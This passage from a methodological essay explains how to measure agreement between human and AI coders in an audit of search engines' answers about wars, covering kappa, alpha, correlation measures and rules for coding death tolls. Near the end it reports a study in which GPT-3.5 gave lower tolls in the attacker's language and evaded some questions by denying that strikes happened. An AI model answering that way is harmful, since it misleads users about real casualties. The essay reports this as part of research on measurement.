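The table of counts is more informative than either coefficient. Each coder used "no" 6 times, but they agreed on only two of those answers. Agreement on "no" is therefore 33%, compared with 96% on "yes". Both coders put the overall share of answers that name a source at 94%, so the disagreement hardly matters if the auditor only wants that figure. It matters a lot if she wants to know which engine leaves sources out, because the coders mostly gave "no" to different answers.

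Kappa and alpha usually give similar results, but they differ when the disagreements all go one way. Suppose both coders say "yes" to 30 answers, both say "no" to 30, and they disagree on 40. If each coder says "yes" in 20 of the disagreements, kappa and alpha are both 0.20. If the first coder says "yes" in all 40, alpha stays at 0.20 while kappa rises to 0.31. Kappa rises because the coders now say "yes" at different rates, which lowers the agreement expected by chance, while they still agree on 60 answers. This makes kappa awkward for an auditor who is worried about coders that lean to one side.

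Alpha can also handle more than two coders, missing codes and ordered scores. Kappa is more familiar, and kappa values are easier to compare with earlier studies. The auditor's best option is probably to publish alpha with the table of counts, so that readers can calculate the coefficient they prefer.

If a code is too rare to test agreement on, a researcher can add answers likely to receive it. She should report that she did this, because the new agreement coefficient describes the enriched sample and not the whole audit.

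### When a near miss counts

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 4 against a 5 for even-handedness counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger differences a larger penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The most common version uses quadratic weights, so the penalty is the square of the difference. The penalty is 1 for a one-point difference, 4 for a two-point difference, and 16 for the largest possible difference on the audit's 5-point scale.

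Suppose two coders score 100 answers and each gives every score from 1 to 5 exactly 20 times. They agree on 60 answers. If they are one point apart on the other 40, ordinary kappa is 0.50 and weighted kappa is 0.90. If one coder says 1 and the other says 5 on all 40, ordinary kappa is still 0.50, but weighted kappa falls to −0.60. The weights help in this case because ordinary kappa ignores the size of a disagreement.

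Weighted kappa also depends on how widely the scores are spread. If both coders use only 3 and 4, equally often, and again differ by one point on 40 answers, weighted kappa is 0.20 instead of 0.90. An engine whose answers are all middling can therefore have a much lower weighted kappa than one whose answers vary, even if the coder is equally consistent with both.

Alpha can use squared differences in the same way, and Gwet's AC1 has a weighted version, AC2. Some studies instead report a correlation, which is a weaker test of agreement because it measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If one coder always scores one point lower than another, their scores can correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

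### One coder twice, two coders, and a coder with a person

"High agreement" in a paper might mean that a coder agreed with itself, with another model or with a person. Running the same coder again tests for random variation, and using a different model tests whether the scores depend on the choice of coder. Comparing the coder with people tests whether it applies the rubric as they would.

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) made all three comparisons in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of 284 software tasks for AI agents. For part of the score, a judge model applies each task's list of yes-or-no criteria one at a time.

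| Comparison | Material | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with itself | 30 answers, five runs | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 | 1,306 judgements | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 | the same | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 | the same | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with people | 200 judgements | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 with people | the same | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with people | the same | 0.78 |

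Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of the criteria. Two different models disagreed with each other far more often, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of judge and very little from random variation. An auditor who reported only the self-agreement of 0.98 would make her codes seem much more certain than they are, because even a program that gave every answer a 3 would agree with itself perfectly.

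The human comparison used a smaller sample and different, mostly older models, so it does not show that the judges agreed better with people than with each other.

Agreement between language models and human raters varies widely between studies. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from 2022 to 2025 in which language models marked essays. Weighted kappa was the most common measure, and it ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the range is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that an auditor can't assume an agreement figure from another study's essays holds for answers about Sudan.

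The auditor should also say who her human coders are, whether they saw the automated scores, and how well they agreed with each other. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores users' writing by the users' own rubrics. They checked its judge on a dataset annotated by experts and again with two human experts, but neither check would show how a typical user might apply the same rubric. If two people who know the war in Sudan agree only moderately about even-handedness, an automated coder that agrees moderately with each of them may be doing as well as any coder could.

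### Forty-six configurations and 150 refugees who don't exist

The closest large test to the audit comes from humanitarian aid. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 model configurations on 150 short interview transcripts, in each of which a refugee describes what their household still needs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the transcripts from outlines, because the researchers thought it would be wrong to reuse real interviews without new consent. Many were deliberately vague, indirect or mostly off the subject.

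Two experienced coders sorted each transcript by its main need, choosing from nine codes such as food, physical safety and "inclusivity", which covers discrimination. They disagreed on 8 of the 150 transcripts (5.3%), for an alpha of 0.938. A lead researcher settled those cases, and the resulting codes became the standard. Every model then coded every transcript seven times with the same written definitions, and its most frequent code for each transcript became its final one.

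Of the 46 configurations, 32 had an alpha of at least 0.80 against the standard. Alphas ranged from 0.169 for Mistral Large 3 to 0.922 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reliable models gave nearly the same codes in all seven runs, while Mistral Large 3's codes varied between runs on a third of the transcripts.

Turning on a model's reasoning made a large difference:

| Model | Alpha without reasoning | Alpha with reasoning |
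|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.606 | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.664 | 0.899 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.672 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.733 | 0.868 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.853 |

(The right-hand column shows each model's best reasoning setting, which flatters it slightly.)

Marston and colleagues conclude that several models code about as reliably as experienced people. The figures of 0.938 and 0.922 are close, but the first measures agreement between two people, whereas the second measures a model's agreement with the standard that those people helped to make. If the lead researcher always sided with one of the two coders, each coder departed from the standard on only about four transcripts on average, which would be an alpha of roughly 0.97. That figure would overstate the coders' reliability, since the standard consists mostly of their own codes.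 A fair comparison needs codes from a third person who had no part in making the standard.

There are other reasons for caution. The transcripts are synthetic, and one of the tested models wrote them, though that model didn't rank first. Marston and several other researchers work for KoboToolbox, which offers automated coding in its software. The paper does report the models that did badly.

The researchers also measured how serious each disagreement was. The human coders had rated how relevant every other need was to each transcript, so a wrong code earned half credit if it named an important secondary need, 0.15 if it named a topic mentioned in passing, and nothing if the topic was absent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had almost the same total, 92.9% and 93.0%. Sonnet matched the standard slightly less often, but when it was wrong it nearly always chose another important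 need, while gpt-oss-120b more often chose something the speaker had only mentioned. Choosing a topic mentioned only in passing is probably the worse mistake for an aid agency, but alpha does not distinguish between the two.

### Where 0.67 and 0.80 come from

Marston and colleagues call a model reliable at an alpha of 0.80 or more, tentative from 0.67 to 0.79, and unreliable below that. These cut-offs are conventions, not calculated thresholds for trustworthy research. They come from Krippendorff, who offered them as working rules for content analysis and thought the level a study needs should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

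Other conventions describe the same values differently. Li and colleagues use bands adapted from those of the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who described their original divisions as arbitrary. A kappa of 0.70 is "good" on that scale, whereas an alpha of 0.70 supports only tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's.

A cut-off also makes small differences look important. With 150 transcripts, a model that scores exactly 0.80 has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.07, so it could belong in either of the top two groups. Marston and colleagues also apply the boundaries inconsistently. They place Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, at 0.651, in the tentative group in one passage and in the unreliable group in another, and they count a model with a higher score, 0.664, as unreliable.

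The rare-code example shows a more basic problem. Two coders who disagree on 8 answers in 100 could have an alpha of 0.29 and be judged unreliable, or an alpha of 0.84 and be judged reliable, depending only on how many answers name a source. Someone who wanted to pass the test could switch to AC1 and pass in both cases.

An agreement cut-off also cannot detect differential error. A coder that makes mistakes on only 4% of yes-or-no codes can rank engine C last if all those mistakes count against C, yet it will have higher agreement than a coder that makes random mistakes on 15%. The auditor learns more by comparing the rankings that each coder's scores produce.

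### Changing the form of the rubric

If agreement is lower than an auditor would like, she may want to rewrite the rubric. She could keep a single score for the whole answer and describe each level. She could count how many items from a list the answer contains. Or she could score several criteria separately and combine the scores with weights.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared these forms. Five models marked four kinds of work that experts had already scored: school essays, answers to harmful requests, written answers about biology, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The study measured error as the average distance between the model's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. An error of 0.12 would be about half a point on the audit's scale from 1 to 5.

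The ranges below cover all five models, and lower is better.

| Work | Single rubric | List of items | Split criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.119–0.136 | not tested | 0.136–0.180 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098–0.146 | not tested | 0.196–0.387 |
| Biology answers | 0.120–0.263 | 0.136–0.155 | not tested |
| DNA orders | 0.038–0.105 | 0.076–0.131 | not tested |

A single call with the full rubric did best overall. On the biology answers, the list of items helped the weaker models but not GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for example, fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Most of these differences could be due to chance. Smaller models may have trouble applying many requirements at once, which would explain why checking one at a time helps them.

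Dev and colleagues also tried two automated ways to improve the instructions. In the first, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, which made little difference on the essays but raised the error on harmful requests to between 0.436 and 0.524. In the second, a program tuned the prompt on artificial examples, and the results were erratic. For example, GPT-4o's error on the essays rose from 0.119 to 0.333. All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and none is a reasoning model, so the advantage of the single rubric may not hold for newer models.

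A more recent study, *PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite. In it, people and models judged 100 pieces of code that produce charts and web pages. In one condition, the judges gave each piece a single overall score. In the other, they used a rubric that a model had written for that task, with separate criteria for the code and the picture it produced. Twenty people took part, and each piece received two human ratings in each condition.

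| Judge | Alpha with people, single score | Alpha with people, split criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.303 | 0.861 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.386 | 0.889 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.514 | 0.918 |

The judges also ranked the pieces more like the people did, though this improvement was smaller. Kendall's tau-b, which measures how often two sets of scores rank a pair of items the same way, rose from 0.28–0.44 to 0.64–0.67.

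The RAND and PrismaCoder results conflict less than they seem to. RAND kept the experts' original scores and changed only the models' rubric, to test whether split criteria could reproduce the experts' judgement. In PrismaCoder, people and models both switched to the split criteria, so both sets of scores changed. The higher alpha shows that people and models agree more when they answer the same narrow questions, but not that those answers add up to a better judgement.

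### Does more agreement mean better measurement?

An example from Sun and colleagues shows how a single overall score can differ from a score based on split criteria. A model had to reproduce a web page, and it put the footer too high, covering part of a button. The judge that gave a single score detected this error and awarded 78 out of 100. Under the split criteria for appearance, the page failed four of five checks and scored 0.18 out of 1.

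The misplaced footer caused three of those four failures. It broke the order of the page, wasn't at the bottom, and hid part of a button. The fourth failure was that the buttons had sharp corners instead of rounded ones. Any careful coder would probably give the same five verdicts, so agreement on the 0.18 would be high. But that agreement wouldn't show whether 0.18 is a fairer score than 78, which depends on how bad a misplaced footer is.

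Sun and colleagues have some separate evidence for their rubric. They trained one model on examples selected with the rubric and another on the same number selected by single scores. The first did better on every benchmark, by up to 24 points, though the difference on one was less than a point. This supports using the rubric to choose training data, but it doesn't show whether split criteria would help an auditor measure even-handedness better.

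Agreement can also rise because difficult criteria have been removed. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute their high kappas to short, self-contained criteria. They also had three experts review the criteria, and removed any that at least two found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. This is sensible for a benchmark, but the kappas describe only the criteria that remained.

The auditor could get almost perfect agreement by replacing "How even-handed is the answer?" with "Does the answer mention both sides?" But an answer can mention both armies and still repeat one army's account as fact, so the new code would be more reliable but less valid, meaning that it would be a worse measure of even-handedness. Before adopting narrower questions, she could ask people who know the wars to give some answers an overall score without seeing those questions. If the combined codes rank the answers very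 differently from those scores, the narrower questions miss something that matters.

### Resampling the questions

Any agreement figure from a limited number of answers needs a confidence interval. In the rare-code example, if the coders had both said "yes" to two of the answers they disagreed on, the cells would be 90, 3, 3 and 4. Percent agreement would rise from 0.92 to 0.94, and kappa from 0.29 to 0.54. The standard formula for large samples gives the original kappa a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.65, which is so wide that it is nearly useless.

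The bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty of every coefficient in this section. It treats the collected data as a stand-in for all the data one might have collected, and draws new samples from it to see how much the result varies. Dev and colleagues drew 1,000 such samples for each of their error rates.

The auditor has to draw whole questions, because the results for the four answers to one question are likely to be similar, as with the guesses about masked answers. Drawing answers one at a time would make the interval too narrow.

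She would proceed as follows.

1. She draws 30 questions at random from the 30 on each war, putting each one back before the next draw. Some questions will appear two or three times and others not at all.
2. For every question drawn, she takes all four answers with both coders' codes. This gives her a new set of 360.
3. She calculates the coefficient for that set.
4. She repeats this 2,000 times and sorts the results. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

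If the coders agree on 92% of the 360 answers and every answer is independent, the margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points. If the coders always either agree on all four answers to a question or disagree on all four, the 360 answers amount to only 90 independent observations, and the margin doubles to 5.6 points. The actual margin will fall between these two values, and resampling whole questions estimates it without assuming how similar the four answers are.

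She can use the same draws to test whether agreement is lower for one engine than for another. In each new set, she subtracts engine C's coefficient from engine A's, and looks at the middle 95% of the differences. Because both engines answered the same questions, an unusually hard question affects both coefficients.

### A separate figure for each criterion, engine and war

A single coefficient for the whole audit could hide almost any of the problems that blinding is meant to prevent. Total scores, for instance, can hide disagreement on individual criteria. The tool by Bai and colleagues multiplies the score for each criterion by a weight, adds the results and divides by the number of levels. In their example, the weights are 25, 20, 30 and 25, and scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3 on a five-level rubric give a total of 56. A second coder who chose 2, 2, 3 and 4 would also arrive at 56, despite disagreeing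 with the first on half the criteria.

An average over different codes can also hide poor performance on one of them. In the humanitarian benchmark, gpt-oss-120b had a slightly higher alpha than Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.876 against 0.853. But on the 19 transcripts where the main problem was discrimination, Opus was among the strongest models, while gpt-oss-120b got fewer than 80% right. Like other models that did poorly on this code, it tended to record the service that someone had been refused, such as medical treatment, and miss the discrimination behind the refusal. Physical safety was difficult for 13 of the 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined closely. An aid agency that looked only at alpha could choose the model that was worse at identifying people at risk of exclusion.

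An overall figure can also hide bias against an engine. Suppose two coders score 100 answers, 25 from each engine, and the first uses all five scores equally often. The second matches the first coder's scores for engines A, B and D, but scores every answer from engine C one point lower. Weighted kappa is still about 0.94, which most readers would call excellent, yet percent agreement is 100% for A, B and D and 0% for C.

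The 200 judgements that Raghavendra and colleagues used in their check with people covered answers by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both of which were also among the judges. The published kappas combine the two sets of answers, so they can't show whether a judge agreed less with people about its own answers. A comparison with human coders, split by engine, is one of the few ways the auditor can detect self-preference without relying on other models.

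Coefficients for separate engines or wars aren't directly comparable, because they depend on how common each code is and how spread out the scores are. If engine B always names a source, both coders will say "yes" every time, and kappa is 0 divided by 0. She should publish the counts and percent agreement next to each coefficient. For even-handedness, she should also publish the signed average difference between the coders. In the example with engine C, that difference is zero for three engines and one point for the fourth, which is much easier to interpret than any kappa.

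With four engines and three wars, the audit has 12 combinations, with 30 answers each. Even at 92% agreement, the margin of error for one combination is about 10 percentage points. A rare code may also appear only once or twice in a combination. Figures for single combinations are therefore too uncertain to rank the coder's performance, but the auditor can use them to decide which answers a person should read first.

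## Measuring agreement on numbers

The auditor also needs to measure agreement on numbers, such as death tolls and scores out of 100. The right statistic depends on where the coder gets the number.

### Copying a number and choosing one

The audit's coder records a death toll by copying the number from the answer. If the answer gives a toll of 60, a code of 58 is a mistake. A quality score can't be copied from the answer, so one careful coder might give an answer 72 out of 100 and another might give it 68 without either being wrong.

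A coder that copies numbers should usually get them exactly right, but it can occasionally make a very large mistake, such as dropping a zero or recording the number of wounded instead of the number of dead. Coders that choose numbers, by contrast, will often differ by a little and rarely by a lot.

For copied numbers, the auditor should first count how often two coders recorded exactly the same figure. If both find a death toll in 280 of the 360 answers and record the same one in 266, they agree on 95% of those 280. She can then read the other 14 answers to find out what went wrong. The average difference between the coders would be of little use, since a single extra zero could account for most of it.

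Exact matches matter much less when coders choose a number, because a 72 and a 73 mean practically the same thing. The researcher needs to know how far apart the scores are and whether one coder tends to score higher.

### From Pearson's correlation to limits of agreement

The most familiar measure is the correlation coefficient that Karl Pearson developed in the 1890s. It measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For coders A and B,

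Pearson correlation = cov ÷ (sA × sB)

where sA and sB are the standard deviations of their numbers, and cov is the covariance, the average product of the two coders' deviations from their own means.

Pearson's correlation is useful when two measures have different units and so can't be expected to give identical numbers. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) scored how far models' answers in different languages leaned towards Russia or Ukraine, on a scale from −100 to 100. He compared these scores with the percentage of people in 35 countries who view Russia favourably, and found a correlation of 0.57.

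Two coders using the same scale should give the same numbers, and even a perfect correlation doesn't mean that they do. The intraclass correlation deals with this problem in one of its two main forms. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out six versions in *Intraclass Correlations* (1979), and Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong distinguished consistency from absolute agreement in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (1996). For single scores from two coders, the formulas reduce to

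consistency = 2 cov ÷ (sA² + sB²)

absolute agreement = 2 cov ÷ (sA² + sB² + D² − V ÷ n)

where D is the average difference between the coders, V is the variance of their differences, and n is the number of answers. The last term removes the part of D² that chance alone would be expected to produce.

Suppose coder A gives five answers 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and coder B scores each one 10 points lower. Consistency is 1.00 and absolute agreement is 0.83. If one coder scores all four engines, consistency is enough, because taking 10 points off every answer doesn't change the gaps between engines. If different coders score different engines, or if 60 is a pass mark, the auditor needs absolute agreement.

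Some studies report the intraclass correlation for the average of several coders' scores, which is higher than the correlation for a single coder. If the single-coder correlation is 0.60, the correlation for the average of two such coders' scores is 0.75. An auditor whose final scores come from one coder should report the 0.60.

Lawrence Lin proposed a similar measure in *A Concordance Correlation Coefficient to Evaluate Reproducibility* (1989):

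Lin's coefficient = 2 cov ÷ (sA² + sB² + D²)

It equals Pearson's correlation multiplied by a penalty for any difference in the coders' averages or spreads, and it reaches 1 only if every pair of numbers is identical. With many answers it is almost the same as absolute agreement, because V ÷ n becomes very small. (Lin divides by n when calculating variances, while the intraclass correlation uses n − 1. This matters only in small samples.)

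Martin Bland and Douglas Altman argued against using correlation to compare two methods of measurement in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement* (1986). They recommended looking at the differences directly, by plotting them against the average of the two measurements and calculating

limits of agreement = D ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

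If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between these limits. The limits are easy to interpret because they are in the same units as the scores. On a 100-point scale, limits of −3 and +3 would hardly matter, while limits of −25 and +25 would make a single score nearly useless. No formula can set the acceptable width, so the auditor should choose it before she sees the results.

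### A coder that doubles every death toll

Suppose coder A correctly records tolls of 100, 200, 1,000, 5,000 and 40,000 from five answers, and coder B always records double. The table gives each measure for the original figures and for their base-10 logarithms. Logarithms are common for numbers of such different sizes because they turn ratios into differences.

| Measure | Original figures | Logarithms |
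|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Limits of agreement | −24,650 to 43,170 deaths | Coder B is always 2 times coder A |

Pearson's correlation is perfect because the five pairs lie on a straight line. Consistency is also perfect on logarithms, because doubling adds 0.301 to every logarithm. Lin's coefficient is 0.95, which many readers would call excellent, even though every figure from coder B is wrong by a factor of two.

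The limits of agreement are also misleading when calculated on the original figures. The lower limit implies that coder B might record 24,650 fewer deaths than coder A, but coder B never records fewer. The differences grow from 100 to 40,000 as the toll rises, so no single pair of limits can describe them.

A plot of ratios makes the error obvious. The auditor divides coder B's figure by coder A's for each answer and plots the ratio against the average toll. Perfect agreement would put every point at a ratio of 1, but here all five are at 2. She should use a logarithmic scale, so that half and double are equally far from 1. She can also calculate the limits of agreement on base-10 logarithms and convert them back to ratios. Limits of −0.18 and 0.22, for example, mean that one coder's toll is usually between 0.66 and 1.66 times the other's.

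A ratio of 10 or 1,000 between the coders' figures usually comes from a misplaced zero or a missed "thousand". Scattered ratios are more likely when the coders picked different figures from the same answer. If she colours the points in the plot by engine and only engine C's are away from the line, she has found differential error.

The coefficients also depend on which tolls are in the sample. If coder B gets the 40,000 right and still doubles the other four, Lin's coefficient on the original figures rises from 0.75 to 0.99, because the one large toll outweighs the rest. Taking logarithms reduces this problem but doesn't remove the effect of the range. If the five tolls were 1,000, 1,200, 1,500, 1,800 and 2,000, doubling them all would give a Lin's coefficient of 0.21 on logarithms instead of 0.95, although the ratio between the coders' figures is 2 in both cases. Coding for a war with widely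 varying tolls can therefore look far more reliable than coding for a war with similar tolls, even when the coder makes the same mistake in both.

### Rules for counting the dead

Two careful coders can record different numbers from the same text, and no statistic can show which is right. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Casara and Maass, 2025) quotes a CNN report on an Israeli operation in Nuseirat, Gaza, in June 2024. One hospital had counted 142 bodies and another 94. An Israeli military spokesperson put the casualties at under 100 and didn't know how many were civilians. A coder asked for "the death toll" could record 142, 94, their sum of 236, or 100.

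The auditor therefore has to write her rules before she measures agreement. They might look like this:

| Text in the answer | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| "between 80 and 120 dead" | Lowest 80, highest 120 |
| "at least 60 dead" | Lowest 60, highest blank |
| "under 100 dead" | Lowest blank, highest 99 |
| "dozens of deaths" | No number, marked as vague |
| "60 dead and 140 wounded" | 60 |
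| "60 dead, including 25 civilians" | 60 in total, 25 civilians |
| "60 dead according to the army, 90 according to the RSF" | Both, each with its source |

For ranges, it is better to record both ends than to let each coder pick a midpoint. The midpoint of "between 1,000 and 10,000" is 5,500 on a linear scale and about 3,200 on a logarithmic one. If both ends are recorded, the analyst can choose the scale later.

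A qualifier such as "at least" needs its own field, because without it a minimum looks the same as an exact count. The language model that AlShebli and colleagues used to extract figures turned "at least 200" into 200, but it also saved the original phrase.

Counting combatants as civilians is a less visible problem, because coders who all do it can still agree perfectly. In a worked example by AlShebli and colleagues, the article gives at least 200 people dead in Israel on 7 October 2023, and the model records them as "Israeli civilians". The article gives no such breakdown, and according to the paper itself, only 69% of the people who died in that attack were civilians, so the model's civilian figure is too high. The audit's coder should record "civilians" only when the answer specifies civilians.

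The coder also needs to record the date of each toll. The reported toll for the same attack was at least 200 on the day and over 1,200 later, and both figures were reasonable when they appeared. An engine that searches the web may give a later toll than one that relies on its training data. Without the date, that difference can look like a disagreement about how many people died.

When an answer contains several figures, the coder should record the one for the episode and period in the question. If the answer gives rival counts, the coder should record them all. Recording only the first or the largest would lose the range of counts, which the even-handedness score rewards.

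The coder also shouldn't correct the engine. If an answer gives the toll of a whole war as the toll of one air strike, the coder should record that number as the strike's toll, because extraction measures what the answer claims. The informed coder, who has the records, judges whether the claim is true.

AlShebli and colleagues kept only figures for groups of three or more, which is fine for counting how often newspapers report victims in numbers. In the audit, the same rule would exclude small death tolls, so a correct answer about a strike that killed two people would be counted as missing.

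She can refine these rules on a few practice answers. The coders should then apply them to new answers, since agreement on the practice answers would partly reflect the discussion that produced the rules.

### One hundred articles without the outlet's name

AlShebli and colleagues provide a rare large example of extracting figures from war reporting. They collected 14,280 articles about Israel and Gaza from the *New York Times*, the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera English, covering the first year of the war. A language model extracted from each article the number of civilians harmed, which side they belonged to and whether they included children.

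To check the model, the researchers drew 25 articles at random from each outlet. Two raters from the research team independently validated the model's output, using files with neutral identifiers and no outlet metadata. They discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, with a third author deciding when necessary. The check used two measures:

precision = relevant figures extracted ÷ all figures extracted

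recall = relevant figures extracted ÷ all relevant figures in the articles

Precision was 97.1% and recall was 97.0%. The model assigned 99.0% of the figures to the correct side and was right about children 99.1% of the time. Precision and recall suit extraction better than a correlation because they count missed and irrelevant figures as mistakes. A correlation leaves these figures out because it needs a number from both coders.

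The results are encouraging, but the paper doesn't report a separate rate for copying the value correctly, or how often the two raters agreed before their discussion. The raters also checked the model's output instead of making their own list first, which may have biased them towards its choices.

The raters may also have been able to recognize the outlets. In the worked example, the article's text itself opens with "(CNN)". The phrase "Hamas-run health ministry" would also have been a strong clue, since it appears 800 times in the BBC's sentences with victim figures, 18 times in CNN's and 4 times in Al Jazeera's.

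The study's main findings compare the four outlets, but the published percentages combine them. A 3% error rate is too small to matter for most purposes, but the model was less accurate at the next step, coding whether each figure had a source. On a sample of 400 figures, its accuracy was 93%, its precision 100%, and its recall only 85%, so it missed about 28 sources.

One finding is that the BBC named a source for 50.6% of its figures on Palestinian victims but only 16.9% of those on Israeli victims. The sample included 100 BBC figures, about 38 of which would have been on Israeli victims. If 13 of the 28 missed sources belonged to that group, there would be no gap. Nothing suggests that they did, and it would be quite a coincidence. The combined recall can't rule it out, but separate recall figures for each outlet and side could.

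### When there is no figure

An engine may also give no death toll. The auditor should record this as a separate yes-or-no code and measure agreement on it with a table of counts and Krippendorff's alpha. She then compares the numbers only for answers in which both coders found a death toll.

Blanks should not be counted as zeros. Suppose engine C gives a toll of 1,000 in 20 of its 30 answers on a war and no toll in the other 10. Counting the blanks as zeros lowers its average toll to 667, so C appears to understate the deaths when a third of its answers simply lack a toll. An answer that nobody died does have a toll of 0, but the analyst should list such answers separately because 0 has no logarithm and can't be used in a ratio.

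Leaving out the blanks can also mislead her. If engine C gives tolls only for the best-known massacres, its average will be higher than that of an engine that also answers questions about small attacks. She should compare the engines' tolls on the questions they all answered and publish each engine's share of blanks next to the result.

An early study of ChatGPT shows how much this choice can matter. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 in Hebrew and Arabic how many people died in each of 50 Israeli air strikes against Palestinians, and in Turkish and Kurdish how many died in each of 50 Turkish air strikes against Kurds. They repeated every question 50 times in each language.

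The tolls were 34% (± 11) lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% (± 12) lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to evade the question when asked in the attacker's language, by denying that the strike happened or describing another event. In Turkish, for instance, it often described the killing of 13 Turkish captives in a cave, which was not an air strike. Steinert and Kazenwadel left evasive answers out of the main comparison. Counting them as zeros would have raised the average gap to more than 50%.

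(The article gives the evasive answers as 50 in Hebrew, 7 in Arabic, 52 in Turkish and 0 in Kurdish. These are probably percentages, because 50 of the 2,500 answers in each language would be too few to change the gap so much.)

Both versions of the gap are correct, but they measure different things. The 34% covers only the answers in which GPT-3.5 gave a toll, while the larger figure also includes its failures to answer. Separate numbers for the tolls and the failures to answer are easier to interpret than either average.

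The 34% also depends on an unusual formula. For each strike,

gap = (toll in Arabic − toll in Hebrew) ÷ average of the two tolls

Steinert and Kazenwadel divided by the average to limit the influence of outliers. If the gap were the same for every strike, 34% by this formula would mean that the Hebrew toll was about 29% below the Arabic one. Coder B's doubling would count as a gap of 67%. (An earlier version, Kazenwadel and Steinert's *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (2023), reported a gap of 27% ± 11, so citations of the study don't always match.)

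The wording of the prompt affected the blanks too. With a standard instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", GPT-3.5 gave too many vague quantities, and how many it gave varied by language. The researchers therefore told it to act as an expert in quantitative military history, which produced more exact numbers. This made the answers easier to code, though ordinary users would probably have received vaguer ones.

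Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up the Israeli strikes in Arabic news reports, leaving out totals that covered several attacks. GPT-3.5's tolls were too high in both languages, so the higher tolls weren't more accurate. They suggest that the model confused the strikes with deadlier events or with running totals.

### Later models

Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict. Again, the average tolls were higher in Arabic and Kurdish, and evasive answers were more common in Hebrew and Turkish. GPT-4 evaded less often than GPT-3.5 but also gave fewer exact tolls. As models become more cautious about numbers, the yes-or-no code may be more informative than the tolls.

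Chupilkin tested three models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in 112 languages and found that the language of the question still affected their answers. Each model rated its agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times in every language, giving 67,200 ratings in total. Chupilkin then subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones.

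The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language. The score was −70.5 in Ukrainian and −45.0 in Russian, a difference of about 25 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The weakest lean was −27.3, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. All three models produced broadly similar patterns across countries.

These numbers are judgements, not death tolls, so they don't show whether the gap that Steinert and Kazenwadel found still exists. A model might agree with different statements in Russian and Ukrainian and still give the same toll for a strike, especially if it can search the web. The reverse could also happen if the model finds different news reports in each language.

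The auditor can avoid the problem by asking all 90 questions in one language. If she wants to study several languages, she should ask every engine the same questions in each one and plot the ratio of the tolls for each pair. She also needs to check the coder in every language, since a coder that misreads Arabic numerals or confuses "killed" with "wounded" in Hebrew could create a gap between languages that isn't in the answers.

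## When coders agree and are still wrong

An agreement coefficient compares coders with each other, so it can't detect a mistake that they all make. Suppose engine B usually works its sources into its sentences, as in "Reuters counted 60 dead", while engine A puts them in brackets at the end. Two automated coders that look for brackets will both miss many of B's sources and will agree almost perfectly, but wrongly, that B names few.

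Coders can also all make the same mistake because they share training data, can see the engine name, or have a prompt that leaves out something they need. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) had three language models code the messages players sent each other in three published experiments. Groups of players often invented shorthand, which human research assistants understood but the models systematically misread until the prompt explained it. Adding more models raised agreement with the research assistants only modestly, which the researchers attribute to biases the models share.

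### What low agreement rules out

When every answer has a correct code, low agreement between coders is a good reason to distrust their scores. If two coders disagree on 30% of yes-or-no codes, one of them must be wrong each time. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, and at least one coder is wrong on 15% or more of the answers. High agreement doesn't show that either coder is accurate, because both could be wrong wherever they agree.

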